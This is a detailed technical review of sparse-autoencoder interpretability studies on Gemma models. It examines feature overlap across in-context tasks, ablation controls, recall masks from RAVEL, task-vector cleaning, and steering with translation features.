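Word content and PrOntoQA share 12 features in the ReLU SAE, the most of any pair, but they also have the lowest IoU. The PrOntoQA set has 78 features and the word-content set only 25, so their IoU could not have exceeded 25/78, or 0.32. The same two tasks share eight features in the Matryoshka SAE. The overlap coefficients are fairly close, at 0.48 in the ReLU SAE and 0.57 in the Matryoshka SAE.

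These unequal sizes account for roughly 65% to 83% of the IoU gap between the ReLU and Matryoshka SAEs for word content and PrOntoQA, depending on whether one equalizes the size ratios or the overlap coefficients first. The gap is about 0.18. If the ReLU SAE kept its actual set sizes but had the Matryoshka overlap coefficient of 0.57, its IoU would rise only from 0.13 to 0.16. If it kept its own coefficient of 0.48 but its sets had the same size ratio as the Matryoshka sets, its IoU would be 0.25.

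Even so, word content and translation do overlap less in the ReLU SAE than in the Matryoshka SAE. Their sets in the ReLU SAE have 25 and 27 features, so size hardly limits their IoU, which could reach 0.93. No pair in that SAE has a higher IoU than word content and PrOntoQA, so word content and translation can share at most six features. A seventh would raise their IoU to 0.16, above that maximum. Their overlap coefficient is therefore at most 0.24, compared with 0.57 in the Matryoshka SAE.

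In the ReLU SAE, IoU is almost useless for measuring feature overlap between copying and PrOntoQA because copying has only five features and PrOntoQA has 78. Even if every copying feature were also a PrOntoQA feature, the IoU would be only 0.06.

The Matryoshka counts also imply that word content, translation and PrOntoQA all share at least two features. Word content has 14 features, of which eight are also in the translation set and eight in the PrOntoQA set, and two groups of eight drawn from 14 must have at least two members in common. Translation shares as many features with word content as PrOntoQA does, even though the answer to a translation prompt isn't in the prompt. This is evidence against the idea that the shared features only copy. They might represent something broader, such as the need to continue a pattern set by examples, or something that has little to do with the tasks,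 such as being at the end of a long and repetitive prompt.

All these counts are small. If copying and word content shared three features in the TopK SAE instead of four, their IoU would fall from 0.40 to 0.27 and their overlap coefficient from 0.80 to 0.60. Features are counted only if they meet a threshold of being active on 90% of examples, and a slightly different threshold could easily have this effect. Overlaps at 80% and 95% would be useful as well.

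### Ablating each task's set

To test whether the selected features matter, Hoang and colleagues set all of a task's features to zero at the last token and let the rest of the model run. They did the same with 20 random control sets, matched for size, activation frequency and strength. Accuracy before ablation is 100% because they kept only examples the model answers correctly. The table gives percent accuracy after ablating the task's own features, with the control average in parentheses.

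| Task | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 95.7 (98.3) | 65.1 (95.7) | 64.3 (95.8) |
| Word content | 76.5 (93.4) | 18.4 (93.6) | 19.9 (94.7) |
| PrOntoQA | 71.3 (94.4) | 47.1 (95.7) | 17.9 (92.1) |
| Translation | 89.9 (98.7) | 72.9 (98.2) | 66.0 (97.5) |

In all 12 cases, removing the selected features does more damage than the average control removal, often much more. Removing nine TopK features out of 65,536 reduces word content from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine comparable ones leaves it at 93.6% on average. The ReLU features have much weaker effects. Removing 25 of them leaves word content at 76.5%, and removing the five copying features causes a drop of only 4.3 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for the controls.

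The p-values for these drops are below $10^{-300}$, which rules out sampling noise but doesn't show whether the controls were fair. The model answered every example correctly before ablation, so ablation could only turn right answers into wrong ones, and about a thousand such failures are enough to produce a p-value that small. With tens of thousands of examples, even a modest drop in accuracy produces that many failures.

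The spread of the controls is more informative. For word content in the TopK SAE, their standard deviation is 4.0 points. Among 20 numbers, none can be more than about 4.4 standard deviations below the average, so even the worst control left accuracy at about 76% or higher. The same calculation shows that in 11 of the 12 cases, every control lowered accuracy less than the selected set did. The exception is word content in the ReLU SAE, where the calculation narrowly fails to rule out one control that lowered accuracy as much.

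Accuracy that survives an ablation is harder to interpret. The intervention changes one position at one of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers, so later layers can still attend to the earlier tokens and recompute the answer. The 72.9% translation accuracy that remains after ablation in the TopK SAE therefore doesn't mean that other layer-12 features account for 73% of the computation.

The weak ReLU effects could also partly reflect how the ablation works. Adding the reconstruction error back after the ablation restores anything the SAE failed to capture, and ReLU SAEs tend to miss more. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) measured a squared error of 1.66 for one ReLU SAE of this width in the SAEBench collection on Gemma-2-2B, against 1.42 for a TopK SAE, even though the ReLU SAE used more features per token (127 against 80). The L1 penalty also makes ReLU SAEs underestimate activations, so ablating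 a feature removes only part of its contribution, and the rest can return with the error.

### How closely the controls could match

Hoang and colleagues put every feature that passes the 90% rule into the task's set, so the controls must come from features that fail it. Every control feature is therefore active less often than every selected one, except for a few that are active on enough examples overall but too unevenly across families. The controls can closely match the selected features only if many features are just below the threshold.

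The number of good matches available depends on how many features the SAE uses per token. If the TopK SAE keeps 40, the 22 PrOntoQA features, each active at least 90% of the time, would fill about 20 of those 40 places on average. The other 20 or so leave room for at most 25 other features that are active on 80% or more of the examples. All 20 control sets of 22 features would then have to come from the same 25, or include features that are active much less often. An SAE that keeps 320 features per token could have plenty of good matches.

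Poor matching between the selected and control features probably can't explain the largest effects. In the TopK SAE, the controls for word content caused an average drop of 6.4 points. Doubling that to allow for the controls being less active gives about 13 points, far below the 81.6-point drop from the selected features. The drop need not grow in proportion to activity, but it would have to grow extremely fast to reach 81.6. Poor matching could explain most of the effect on copying in the ReLU SAE, where doubling the controls' 1.7-point drop gives 3.4 points, close to the 4.3-point drop from the selected features. It is therefore unclear whether those features contribute anything specific to copying.

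### The shared features on their own

Hoang and colleagues ablated each task's whole set of features and measured the effect on that same task. They do not report ablating the shared features alone, or ablating one task's features while the model performed another task. Their results therefore support the claim that each set matters for its own task, but they do not directly test whether the shared features support several tasks.

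Copying in the TopK SAE comes closest to testing that claim. Four of its five features are also in the word-content set, so ablating the copying set mostly means ablating shared features. Accuracy fell to 65.1%, though the remaining feature could be responsible. Ablating the word-content set gives weaker evidence, because it has five features that the copying set lacks, and these could account for the whole fall to 18.4%.

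Li and Subramani's ablation experiment on attention heads and MLP blocks has not been repeated on these features. Repeating it would mean ablating the four shared features during both tasks, then the unshared ones, and comparing the drops in performance. Ablating the four features on ordinary text would also show whether they matter specifically for copying and word content.

### Dense features and the end of the prompt

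Hoang and colleagues do not mention excluding dense features or checking how often the selected features are active on ordinary text. Sun and colleagues note that several studies have found features active on more than half of all tokens. The overlaps here involve only four, eight and 12 features, so a small number of features that are active almost everywhere could account for all the overlaps.

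Gao and colleagues give an idea of what such features might be. They examined the densest features in several SAEs trained in different ways on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, an older and smaller model. The two densest were the same every time. One was active on about 40% of tokens and became more active later in the text, while the other was active on about 35% and was more active earlier. A third feature marked the first token. They also repeatedly found a "repetition" feature, active on about 20% of tokens.

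If Gemma-2-2B has similar features, one that fires late in the text could easily pass the 90% rule on any task with long prompts. Its presence in two sets would show only that both tasks have long prompts. A repetition feature could also pass, since copying prompts repeat a sequence and the other prompts repeat labels, categories or layout, but it might be part of how the model handles these tasks. Both kinds of feature are dense, so excluding all dense features would discard the interesting kind along with the uninformative one. Someone would have to check what the four TopK features respond to.

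Punctuation seems a less likely explanation for the overlap. PrOntoQA and translation prompts both end in a colon, so they should share features that respond to a colon, but other pairs of tasks have the highest IoU in the ReLU and TopK SAEs. The printed examples of copying and word content end in ordinary words, yet word content shares eight Matryoshka features with each of the two tasks whose prompts end in a colon. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a full word-content prompt must somehow separate a list from its label, and that separator could also be punctuation.

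A better control would keep the format and remove the task. For copying, one could replace the first occurrence of the repeated sequence with other random words, so there is nothing to copy. For word content, one could shuffle the labels so the trigger words no longer predict them. Features that still pass the 90% rule would be responding to the format or to long prompts in general, while those that no longer pass would be much better candidates for a shared in-context mechanism. The selected features were at least absent from the set that Hoang and colleagues chose for a factual-recall task, though they used a different selection rule there.

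### Sparsity and the comparison of architectures

The comparison between SAEs depends on their L0, which Hoang and colleagues don't report. They identify the ReLU SAE as "trainer 0", one of six versions of that SAE. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) explains that the number stands for a sparsity setting.

Karvonen and colleagues aimed for L0 values of 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640 in the six settings, but SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty can miss these targets. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* reports measured L0 values including 127, 474 and 1,272 among Gemma-2-2B ReLU SAEs of this width. Two SAEs from the same collection can therefore differ in L0 by a factor of more than 60.

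L0 directly limits how many features can pass the 90% rule. If 78 of the ReLU SAE's features are each active on at least 90% of PrOntoQA's final tokens, then that SAE must average at least 70 active features on those tokens. A TopK SAE with $k = 40$ has at most 40 active features per token, so at most 44 features could pass. The difference between 78 ReLU features and 22 TopK features might therefore come from the sparsity setting. The same difference in size lowers the ReLU SAE's IoU.

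The value of $k$ is hard to determine from the set sizes. The TopK PrOntoQA set implies that $k$ is at least 20, the lowest setting in the collection. If $k$ were exactly 20, the set's 22 features would make up nearly all the active features at the final token, leaving almost none to distinguish one query from another. This is arithmetically possible but seems unlikely, because the model has to produce different answers.

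Even if L0 were matched, a difference in overlap between two architectures could come from the SAEs' random starting weights, because the experiment used only one SAE of each architecture. Training several of each would show how much the overlap varies by chance. The Matryoshka SAE also differs from the ReLU SAE in both its BatchTopK rule and its nested loss, which is meant to produce more general features. The nested loss can't be necessary for high overlap, because the TopK SAE lacks it and has the highest IoU. A plain BatchTopK SAE with the same L0 would show whether the nested loss raises overlap beyond what the BatchTopK rule produces. The experiment did not include one, although Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs of that kind.

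## In-context tasks compared with factual recall

Hoang and colleagues also selected features for recalling which country a city is in. This answer depends on what the model learned in training, not on a rule in the prompt. In all three SAEs, the features selected for recall don't overlap with those selected for any in-context task. If Gemma-2-2B uses separate features for the two kinds of task, explaining one kind would reveal little about the other. But Hoang and colleagues chose the recall features by a different criterion and at a different token, and either difference alone could explain the lack of overlap.

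### Swapping facts between cities

The recall task comes from RAVEL (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that tests whether an interpretability method can separate the facts a model has learned about one entity. It covers five types of entity, including cities and Nobel laureates. For each of its 3,552 cities, it lists the country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude.

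The test uses an interchange intervention. The researcher runs the model on a prompt about Tokyo and records the activation, then runs it on a prompt about Paris and replaces part of the activation with the matching part from the Tokyo prompt. If that part encodes the country, the model should complete "The city of Paris is located in the country of" with "Japan". If it encodes only the country, the model should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". Unlike zero ablation, an interchange intervention inserts only values that the model produces on real prompts.

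Huang and colleagues score a method by averaging how often the swap changes the target fact and how often it leaves other facts unchanged. Swapping the whole activation in Llama-2-7B scored 40.5% on entities held out from training. Swapping selected SAE features scored 48.6%, and the best supervised method scored 60.1%. Country and language were especially hard to separate, even for the best method.

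This invented example shows how a swap works with SAE features:

| Feature | Paris | Tokyo | Swap it? | Paris after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 6 | 0 | Yes | 0 |
| Japan | 0 | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| French language | 4 | 0 | No | 4 |
| Japanese language | 0 | 4 | No | 0 |
| Name of a city | 3 | 3 | Either | 3 |

The model should now place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. Swapping the last feature makes no difference because that feature is equally active on both cities.

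### Learning which features to swap

Karvonen and colleagues choose the features with a learned mask. Each feature $i$ has an adjustable number $m_i$, and its activation on the Paris prompt becomes a mixture:

$$f_i = \big(1 - \text{sigmoid}(m_i/T)\big)\,f_i^{\text{Paris}} + \text{sigmoid}(m_i/T)\,f_i^{\text{Tokyo}}$$

The sigmoid function rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. The temperature $T$ falls from 1 to 0.0001 during training, which pushes the mixture toward one value or the other. With $m_i = 0.01$, the feature starts as an almost even blend of the two cities' values and ends with Tokyo's value alone.

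Training uses 7,000 examples. In half of them, the swap should change the target fact, and in the other half, it should leave another fact unchanged. The swap takes place at the last token of the city's name. The SAE's reconstruction then replaces the original activation. Karvonen and colleagues don't add the reconstruction error back here because doing so often lowered the scores slightly.

Hoang and colleagues trained such a mask for country. After training, $m_i$ was above zero for 12,900 features in the ReLU SAE, 2,828 in the TopK SAE and 3,654 in the Matryoshka BatchTopK SAE. The in-context sets have between 4 and 78 features.

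The recall sets are larger partly because one mask has to work for hundreds of cities, so features for both Japan and Peru belong in it. There also seems to be little pressure to keep the mask small. Hoang and colleagues describe it as the smallest set of features needed for the swap, but Karvonen and colleagues mention no penalty on its size. They follow *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (Chaudhary and Geiger, 2024), whose training loss has no such penalty either. Huang and colleagues did include a size penalty when they trained masks on neurons.

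Without a penalty, a feature that helps only slightly can be fully switched on. In the four SAEs that Chaudhary and Geiger tested at layers 1 and 5 of GPT-2 small, the country mask included about two-thirds of the features active on a typical city, so being in the mask is weak evidence that a feature represents a country. Korznikov and colleagues' partly random SAE edited facts about as well as a fully trained one, which is another reason for caution.

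### Zero overlap and chance

The ReLU mask covers 19.7% of the dictionary. If the 78 PrOntoQA features were drawn at random from it, about 15 would be in the mask, and the chance of finding none there would be about 1 in 27 million.

The other two SAEs, TopK and Matryoshka, have smaller masks and fewer in-context features. The four TopK sets total 50 features, but copying and word content share four, leaving at most 46 distinct features. The Matryoshka sets total 54, but word content shares eight features with translation and eight with PrOntoQA, leaving at most 38 distinct features.

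| SAE | Features in the mask | Share of dictionary | In-context features | Expected in the mask | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU (PrOntoQA only) | 12,900 | 19.7% | 78 | 15.4 | 1 in 27 million |
| TopK | 2,828 | 4.3% | At most 46 | At most 2.0 | At least 13% |
| Matryoshka | 3,654 | 5.6% | At most 38 | At most 2.1 | At least 11% |

An overlap of zero in either the TopK or the Matryoshka SAE alone is therefore unremarkable. Zero overlap in both is less likely, with a probability of roughly 1.5% to 9% if the two results are independent, but is still modest evidence.

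Only the ReLU SAE's result clearly differs from chance, and not for every task. Copying has five features in that SAE, so a random draw of five would miss the mask 33% of the time. For word content and translation, a random draw would miss it less than 0.5% of the time.

The ReLU calculation shows that the sets overlap less than random draws would. It doesn't show that the difference between following a prompt and recalling a fact is the cause, because a random draw doesn't account for how each set was chosen.

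### Different rules at different tokens

The mask can only learn about features that differ between cities. The formula for the mixture implies that the training signal for $m_i$ is proportional to

$$\big(f_i^{\text{Tokyo}} - f_i^{\text{Paris}}\big)\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial f_i}$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss. As with attribution scores, a feature with the same activation on both cities gets no signal from that pair, however important it is for recall. A feature for "the next word is a country", if it were equally active on every city, would never enter the mask.

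The 90% rule for in-context tasks tends to do nearly the opposite, because it removes features that respond to particular words. If Hoang and colleagues had applied it to recall, it would have removed the features for France and Japan.

The selected features differ in how often they are active. Hoang and colleagues' later analysis required at least eight contexts in which a feature was active. Of the features in the mask, 59% had fewer than eight in the TopK SAE, 52% in the Matryoshka SAE and 40% in the ReLU SAE. By contrast, each feature selected for an in-context task was active on at least 45,000 of 50,000 examples.

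The two rules could select the same feature, since a feature could be active on every prompt and still be stronger for Tokyo than for Paris. But overlap is less likely because the rules use different tokens. The mask uses SAE activations at the city's name, while the in-context rule uses activations at the last token before the answer. In the prompt about Paris, these tokens are "Paris" and "of". Their features would probably differ a great deal, even within the same prompt and task.

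Translation provides a partial check on the effect of the selection rules. None of its 27 ReLU features are in the mask either, although a random draw of 27 would put about five there. Some overlap with recall might be expected, because translation depends on words the model learned in training. The lack of overlap fits an explanation based on the selection rules and the token, which are the same for translation and copying. It is not decisive, because knowing the German for "apple" and knowing where Paris is could use different features anyway.

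The zero overlap in the ReLU SAE suggests that few of the features selected for the in-context tasks are active on almost all text, which makes such features a less likely explanation for the overlaps among those tasks. Features active on almost all text would also be active on city names, usually with slightly different strengths, so a mask with no size penalty should select a good share of them. It selected none. The in-context features could still respond to the end of a prompt or to text that has gone on for a while, since a city name early in a sentence would not activate either kind.

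A fairer comparison would apply each rule to both kinds of task. The 90% rule could select features at the last token of the country prompts, and a trained mask could select which features to swap between two copying prompts with different answers. If the feature sets for the two kinds of task stayed separate under both rules, the tasks would be a much more likely cause of the separation. The recall prompts would also need the same format as the others, because a country question that follows five worked examples is partly an in-context task.

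Hoang and colleagues limit the result to the sets they selected and say it does not show that the whole dictionary divides into two regions.

### Value-like and pointer-like features

Hoang and colleagues explain the separation with an analogy from programming. A value is a piece of data, such as the number 7. A pointer gives the location of data, so the same pointer can lead to a 7 now and a 9 later. They call a feature value-like if it is tied to fixed information. For example, a feature for Paris is relevant whether the text is about the capital of France or about tourism. They call a feature pointer-like if it supports the same operation on whatever the prompt supplies, such as copying the word that followed the current word earlier in the prompt.

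They treat copying, word content and PrOntoQA as pointer-like tasks, country recall as value-like, and translation as in between. These labels describe the tasks, and each feature inherits the label of the task it was selected for. But a feature from the copying set might have nothing to do with copying, and a feature from the mask might help separate two cities only by accident, so the analogy needs to be tested on the features themselves.

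### Testing for a consistent effect

Hoang and colleagues tested whether ablating a feature has the same effect on every prompt. For each prompt where a feature is active, they ran the model once with the full SAE reconstruction and once with that feature removed. They measured the feature's effect on that prompt as the difference between the two runs' logits, the scores from which a model computes its next-token probabilities. Comparing against the reconstruction rather than the original activation keeps the SAE's errors out of the difference.

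They collected up to 64 such effects per feature and scaled each to length one, which leaves only its direction $v_i$. If there are $n$ effects, their average agreement is

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq k} v_i \cdot v_k$$

A value of 1 means that removing the feature always shifts the logits in the same direction. Hoang and colleagues call a feature's effect a single direction if this value is at least 0.8 and one dimension accounts for most of the effects. If a feature doesn't meet both conditions, they look for more complicated patterns, such as effects that lie on one line but sometimes point the opposite way, or that fall into a few groups. They also check whether two, three, four or eight dimensions can account for at least 90% of the directional variation, or whether the effects vary in a few dimensions around a steady average. They describe effects spread over many dimensions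 as diffuse. Some features fit none of these descriptions and get no label.

A feature that does the same job on every prompt can fail this test. Suppose a copying feature raises only the logit of the word to be copied, and 64 prompts have 64 different answers. Removing the feature would lower a different logit each time, so the 64 effects would be perpendicular and $C$ would be 0. Eight dimensions would account for only 8/64, or 12.5%, of the variation, so the feature would count as diffuse even though it always promotes the right answer.

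### In-context effects are mostly diffuse

There are 239 selections in the in-context sets, counting a feature again for each task that selected it. Of these, 159 got no label. Among the 80 that did, 74 were diffuse, three had a single direction and three were low-dimensional. Low-dimensional effects were much more common among the recall features with at least eight usable contexts:

| SAE | Feature set | Features tested | Low-dimensional | Single direction | Diffuse | No label |
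|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Recall | 7,715 | 14.0% | 0.1% | 24.1% | 61.7% |
| ReLU | In-context | 135 | 0.7% | 0% | 21.5% | 77.8% |
| TopK | Recall | 1,167 | 36.3% | 1.2% | 23.7% | 37.8% |
| TopK | In-context | 50 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 38.0% | 58.0% |
| Matryoshka | Recall | 1,750 | 30.3% | 0.3% | 25.8% | 43.4% |
| Matryoshka | In-context | 54 | 1.9% | 3.7% | 48.1% | 46.3% |

The table omits a few recall features that had other patterns. Single directions are rare in both groups, making up three of 239 in-context selections and 25 of 10,632 recall features. Their share is not lower among the in-context features, but three is too few to support a comparison, especially since two are in the Matryoshka SAE and could be one feature that two tasks share. The evidence for a difference between the groups comes from the low-dimensional effects.

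That difference may be partly due to the number of contexts. In-context features are active on nearly every prompt, so they should easily reach the maximum of 64, while a recall feature needs only eight. Eight dimensions can describe any eight effects perfectly, and eight perpendicular effects would pass all of Hoang and colleagues' thresholds for an eight-dimensional pattern. With 64 perpendicular effects, the same feature would be diffuse. Since more than half of the TopK features in the mask had fewer than eight contexts, many of the others may have had only a few more. Giving every feature the same number of contexts would remove this advantage.

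The tasks also differ in where features are ablated, because Hoang and colleagues set the token position separately for each task. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, showed how much this can matter by matching similar features in two SAEs that Google had released for the same model. The usual procedure often led to matched features being ablated at different tokens, even when they encoded almost the same thing. Disagreement between the SAEs seemed to explain 7.6% and 11.9% of the variance in two comparisons, but this share fell to nearly zero when Noël ablated the features at the same token. Some of the difference between recall and in-context features could likewise come from the choice of token.

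Consistent effects are easier to find for features that each correspond to a single token. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) examined such features in six models and three families of SAEs. Ablating one of these features lowered the logit of its token. But a token could depend heavily on its feature in one SAE family and have a nearly redundant feature in another, so even a consistent effect may not carry over to a different SAE.

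### What a reused feature can be expected to do

Despite these confounds, the in-context results show that a feature can be active on almost every example of a task without shifting the output the same way each time. Such a feature's effect on one prompt is a poor guide to its effect on the next. This matters for steering, in which a researcher adds a feature's decoder direction to the activation to change the model's behavior. Hoang and colleagues suggest that steering a model's copying may require an intervention that adapts to the word being copied.

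The diffuse effects are consistent with these features being pointers but do not prove it, because features that affect many unrelated things would also produce them. Ablating whole sets shows that at least some of the selected features matter for their tasks, but not which ones. A more direct test would ablate one feature at a time and measure how much the logit of each prompt's own correct answer falls.

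Hoang and colleagues also caution against extending their conclusions to the unlabeled features, which make up two-thirds of the in-context selections. Their results cover one layer of one model, one dictionary size and highly structured prompts, whereas ordinary writing may mix recall and copying in a single step. The logits also reflect everything that happens after layer 12, so a feature could have a simple, repeatable effect on the next few layers that becomes diffuse only later. Repeating the measurement layer by layer would reveal such an effect.

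## Features that carry out a task in few-shot prompts

Hoang and colleagues chose their copying and translation features because they were active on nearly every prompt, which doesn't show what each feature does. In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) instead started with a vector that makes a model perform a task, found a few SAE features that account for most of its effect, and added those features to prompts for other tasks. If a feature improves a second task, that is evidence of reuse regardless of how often the feature is active there. Most of their experiments used Gemma 1 2B, a Google model with 18 layers.

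### Task vectors

A few-shot prompt gives solved examples followed by an unsolved one, such as "hot → cold, big → small, fast →". Hendel, Geva and Globerson, and separately Todd and colleagues, found that the activation at the arrow holds the task in a form that researchers can move to another prompt. They average this activation over many prompts for the same task:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} h_j$$

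Here $h_j$ is the residual stream at the $j$-th arrow, at one chosen layer. Averaging cancels much of what is specific to "hot" or "big" and keeps what the prompts share. The result is called a task vector. Adding the antonym vector at the arrow in "fast →", with no examples before it, makes the model more likely to answer "slow". The effect is strongest in the middle layers, and Kharlapenko and colleagues used layer 12.

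### Why an SAE encodes task vectors badly

Passing a task vector through an SAE, the obvious way to find its features, gave more than 10 active features on average in Gemma 1 2B. Most were irrelevant to the task, and the reconstruction had a weaker effect than the original vector. *Extracting SAE task features for ICL*, an earlier post from the same project, reports worse results in Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini, where about 100 features were active and the reconstructed vector for translating English into Spanish had almost no effect.

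One reason is that an SAE learns to encode single activations, and an average of many activations may not resemble any of them. Suppose a feature's pre-activation is 6 on half the prompts and −6 on the other half. Its average is 0, so the feature is inactive in the encoded task vector even though it was strongly active on half the prompts. This can't be the whole explanation, because Kharlapenko and colleagues got about the same performance when they encoded each activation first and then averaged the results.

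Accurate reconstruction is also the wrong goal, because dense features can make up much of a vector's length without containing anything about antonyms. In some of the Phi-3 vectors, the 30 or so largest features were dense. Inference-time optimisation, which skips the encoder and searches directly for a few decoder directions that rebuild the vector, has the same problem. It could not keep most of the vector's effect with a small number of features.

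### Cleaning a task vector

Kharlapenko and colleagues therefore optimised the features for their effect on the task. Their algorithm, task vector cleaning, gives each feature an adjustable weight $\theta_i$ and works as follows:

1. Set the weights to the SAE's encoding of the task vector.
2. Decode the weights into a new vector $v_\theta$ and add it at the arrow in 24 prompts that contain no examples.
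3. Measure how improbable the model finds the correct answers, then adjust the weights to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\|\theta\|_1$$

4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the number of active features has stayed the same for 50 rounds.

The first term is the negative log-likelihood of the correct answers, and the second pushes unhelpful weights to zero. The model and the SAE don't change. In Gemma 1 2B the process takes 100 to 200 rounds, or about 40 seconds. It did not work when the initial weights were random.

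Cleaning the task vector removed 50% to 80% of its active features while preserving its effect on the loss in Gemma 1 2B, Phi-3 and two sizes of Gemma 2. It worked better with SAEs with a higher L0. In Gemma 1 2B, 5 to 15 features remained for most tasks. Many had an obvious connection to the task, but *Extracting SAE task features for ICL* reports that some dense features also remained in Phi-3 and that removing them significantly hurt performance.

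Cleaned vectors often outperformed the originals, but this is weak evidence that the model normally uses the chosen features for the task, because an optimiser can find features that raise the probability of the right answers whether or not the model uses them. Horiba, Cho and Yakoh (2026) ran a relevant control without SAEs in *Task Vectors Can Be Linearly Decomposed into Interpretable and Controllable Components*. They split task vectors in Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 models into a part that favours all the allowed labels, a part that favours the correct label over the others, and a remainder. Adjusting the strengths of the first two parts improved accuracy, but adjusting the vector along random directions sometimes did too, though less reliably. Stronger evidence would come from how the features behave on ordinary prompts and text, with no vector added.

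### Execution features and detection features

Kharlapenko and colleagues call many of the surviving features **task-execution features**. In ordinary text, such a feature is most active on the token just before the task is completed. For example, the antonym feature is active on "and" in "hot and cold". In few-shot prompts, the corresponding token is the arrow.

The researchers found a second kind by tracing which features influence the answer. They adapted sparse feature circuits, a method from Marks and colleagues that applies attribution to features and to the connections between them. A **task-detection feature** is active on a token that completes the task, such as "cold" in "hot → cold". These shares of total activation are averages over all tasks:

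| Token | Execution features | Detection features |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow | 89.80% | 0.0% |
| Output word | 6.46% | 96.76% |
| Input word | 3.2% | 3.22% |
| Line break | 0.54% | 0.01% |

A rule that reads only the last token before the answer, like the one Hoang and colleagues used, would therefore miss detection features entirely.

In the antonym prompt, the detection feature is active at layer 11 on "cold" and "small". Attention carries information from those words to the final arrow, and together with the MLP blocks it activates the execution feature at layer 12. The execution feature then makes "slow" more likely. To test this link, Kharlapenko and colleagues ablated each task's strongest detection feature while holding the attention patterns fixed, so the ablation could change the information attention carried but not which tokens it came from. The matching execution features became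 substantially less active. Among the translation tasks, ablating one task's detection feature also weakened the execution features of the others.

The link was unusually weak for two tasks, naming a person's profession and turning a verb into its "-ing" form. For professions, the strongest detection feature responds to journalists. If the other professions have their own detection features, ablating this one would not affect most prompts, which might explain the weak link.

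The names of these features are more specific than the evidence supports. In *Extracting SAE task features for ICL*, the detection feature for the country-to-capital task is active on capitals even when the text doesn't mention their countries. The feature for changing verbs from present to past is active wherever a past-tense verb is likely to come next. Both seem to represent the kind of word the task produces rather than the relation between input and output. If so, two tasks could share a feature because their answers are the same type, even if the model finds those answers differently.

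### Steering one task with another task's feature

The study covers 23 tasks:

- eight factual tasks, such as giving a country's capital, a landmark's continent, a person's language or a football player's position
- six word tasks: antonyms, singular to plural and back, and three changes of verb form
- six translation tasks, between English and each of French, Spanish and Italian, in both directions
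- three list tasks, which ask for the first, second or last of four items.

For each combination of feature and task, Kharlapenko and colleagues multiplied the feature's decoder direction by 15, a strength that had worked well across tasks, and added it at the arrow in 32 prompts without examples. They then compared the loss with that of the unsteered model. Most of the features with a strong effect improved performance on exactly one task.

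Some execution features help with more than one task, mainly in translation. One feature, number 26987, helps with translation from English into all three other languages. The cleaned task vectors combine it with features that are active on foreign text and probably specify the target language. Translation into English has a separate execution feature, number 5579, which is active before English glosses of foreign words, such as "joie de vivre (joy of life)". Feature 13458 is active before a person's occupation, but *Extracting SAE task features for ICL* reports that it improves several tasks that ask for some property of a person.

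The main chart of these results makes the features look more specific than they are. It shows harmful effects (increases in loss) as no effect, rescales the results so that each task's best feature scores 1, and sets scores below 0.2 to zero. If a task's best feature cuts loss by 60%, for example, a feature that cuts it by 10% scores about 0.17 and appears to have no effect. An earlier version of the chart capped increases at 100% of the original loss, although the largest was 350%. Kharlapenko and colleagues also published the results without rescaling or capping. These support the main conclusion that each task vector has only a few features that strongly improve its own task, while the rest have weaker and less specific effects.

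Kharlapenko and colleagues repeated the steering experiment in Gemma 2 2B with Google's SAEs of about 16,000 and 65,000 features. The features were about as specific as in Gemma 1, but no single steering strength worked for all of them, so they chose one for each feature from a range of 30 to 300. The larger SAE seemed to have more features with a strong effect on each task. That could mean that a larger dictionary divides a task among more features, but the researchers note that their sparsity penalty may simply have been too weak.

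### Improving a task and being active on it

Steering can reveal reuse that is not apparent from IoU. If the cleaned vectors for English to French and English to Spanish each had eight features and shared only the general translation feature, their IoU would be 1/15, or about 0.07, even though that feature is important to both tasks.

But steering is also an imperfect test of which features a task uses. A feature can improve a task that doesn't normally use it. For example, a feature that makes city names more likely could help with almost any question whose answer is a city. Steering can also miss a feature the model uses if that feature works only in combination with another. For example, a general translation feature might do little for French unless something else specifies French.

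Subtracting a feature tests whether the model needs it. Kharlapenko and colleagues subtracted execution features at every arrow in prompts with 32 examples. The damage was much less specific than the improvements had been, and features with no clear link to any task also did a lot of harm. This may partly be because they chose, for each feature, a strength that lowered accuracy by at least 10 percentage points on some task. Large subtractions can disrupt a model in ways unrelated to the feature's usual role.

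Ablating whole circuits gave clearer results. The researchers measured faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that remains:

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is performance on the task, $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the part left in place and $\varnothing$ is the model with every feature in the circuit search removed. They ablated the most influential features for one task until faithfulness on that task fell to 0.3, then tested the other tasks. Performance fell mostly on the original task, but the damage also spread between related tasks, such as the translation tasks, or naming a person's language and a place's language. This agrees with the steering results without adding anything artificial to the model. It is less precise about individual features, though, because a circuit needed about 500 nodes (a node is a feature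 on one type of token) to reach a faithfulness of 0.6.

### Translation features in later Gemma models

Two studies from 2026 looked for translation features in other models, using written instructions instead of few-shot examples. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Translation Switch*, searched an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B for features that were often active during English-to-Chinese translation and had a consistent effect. They then doubled the activation of one such feature in four language pairs. Quality is measured by COMET, an automatic score for translations, and failures are outputs in the wrong language, refusals and other unfaithful translations:

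| English into | COMET before | COMET after | Failures before | Failures after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 73.62 | 77.98 | 19.15% | 10.42% |
| Japanese | 44.80 | 47.62 | 30.76% | 17.89% |
| Russian | 54.36 | 55.59 | 29.46% | 16.37% |
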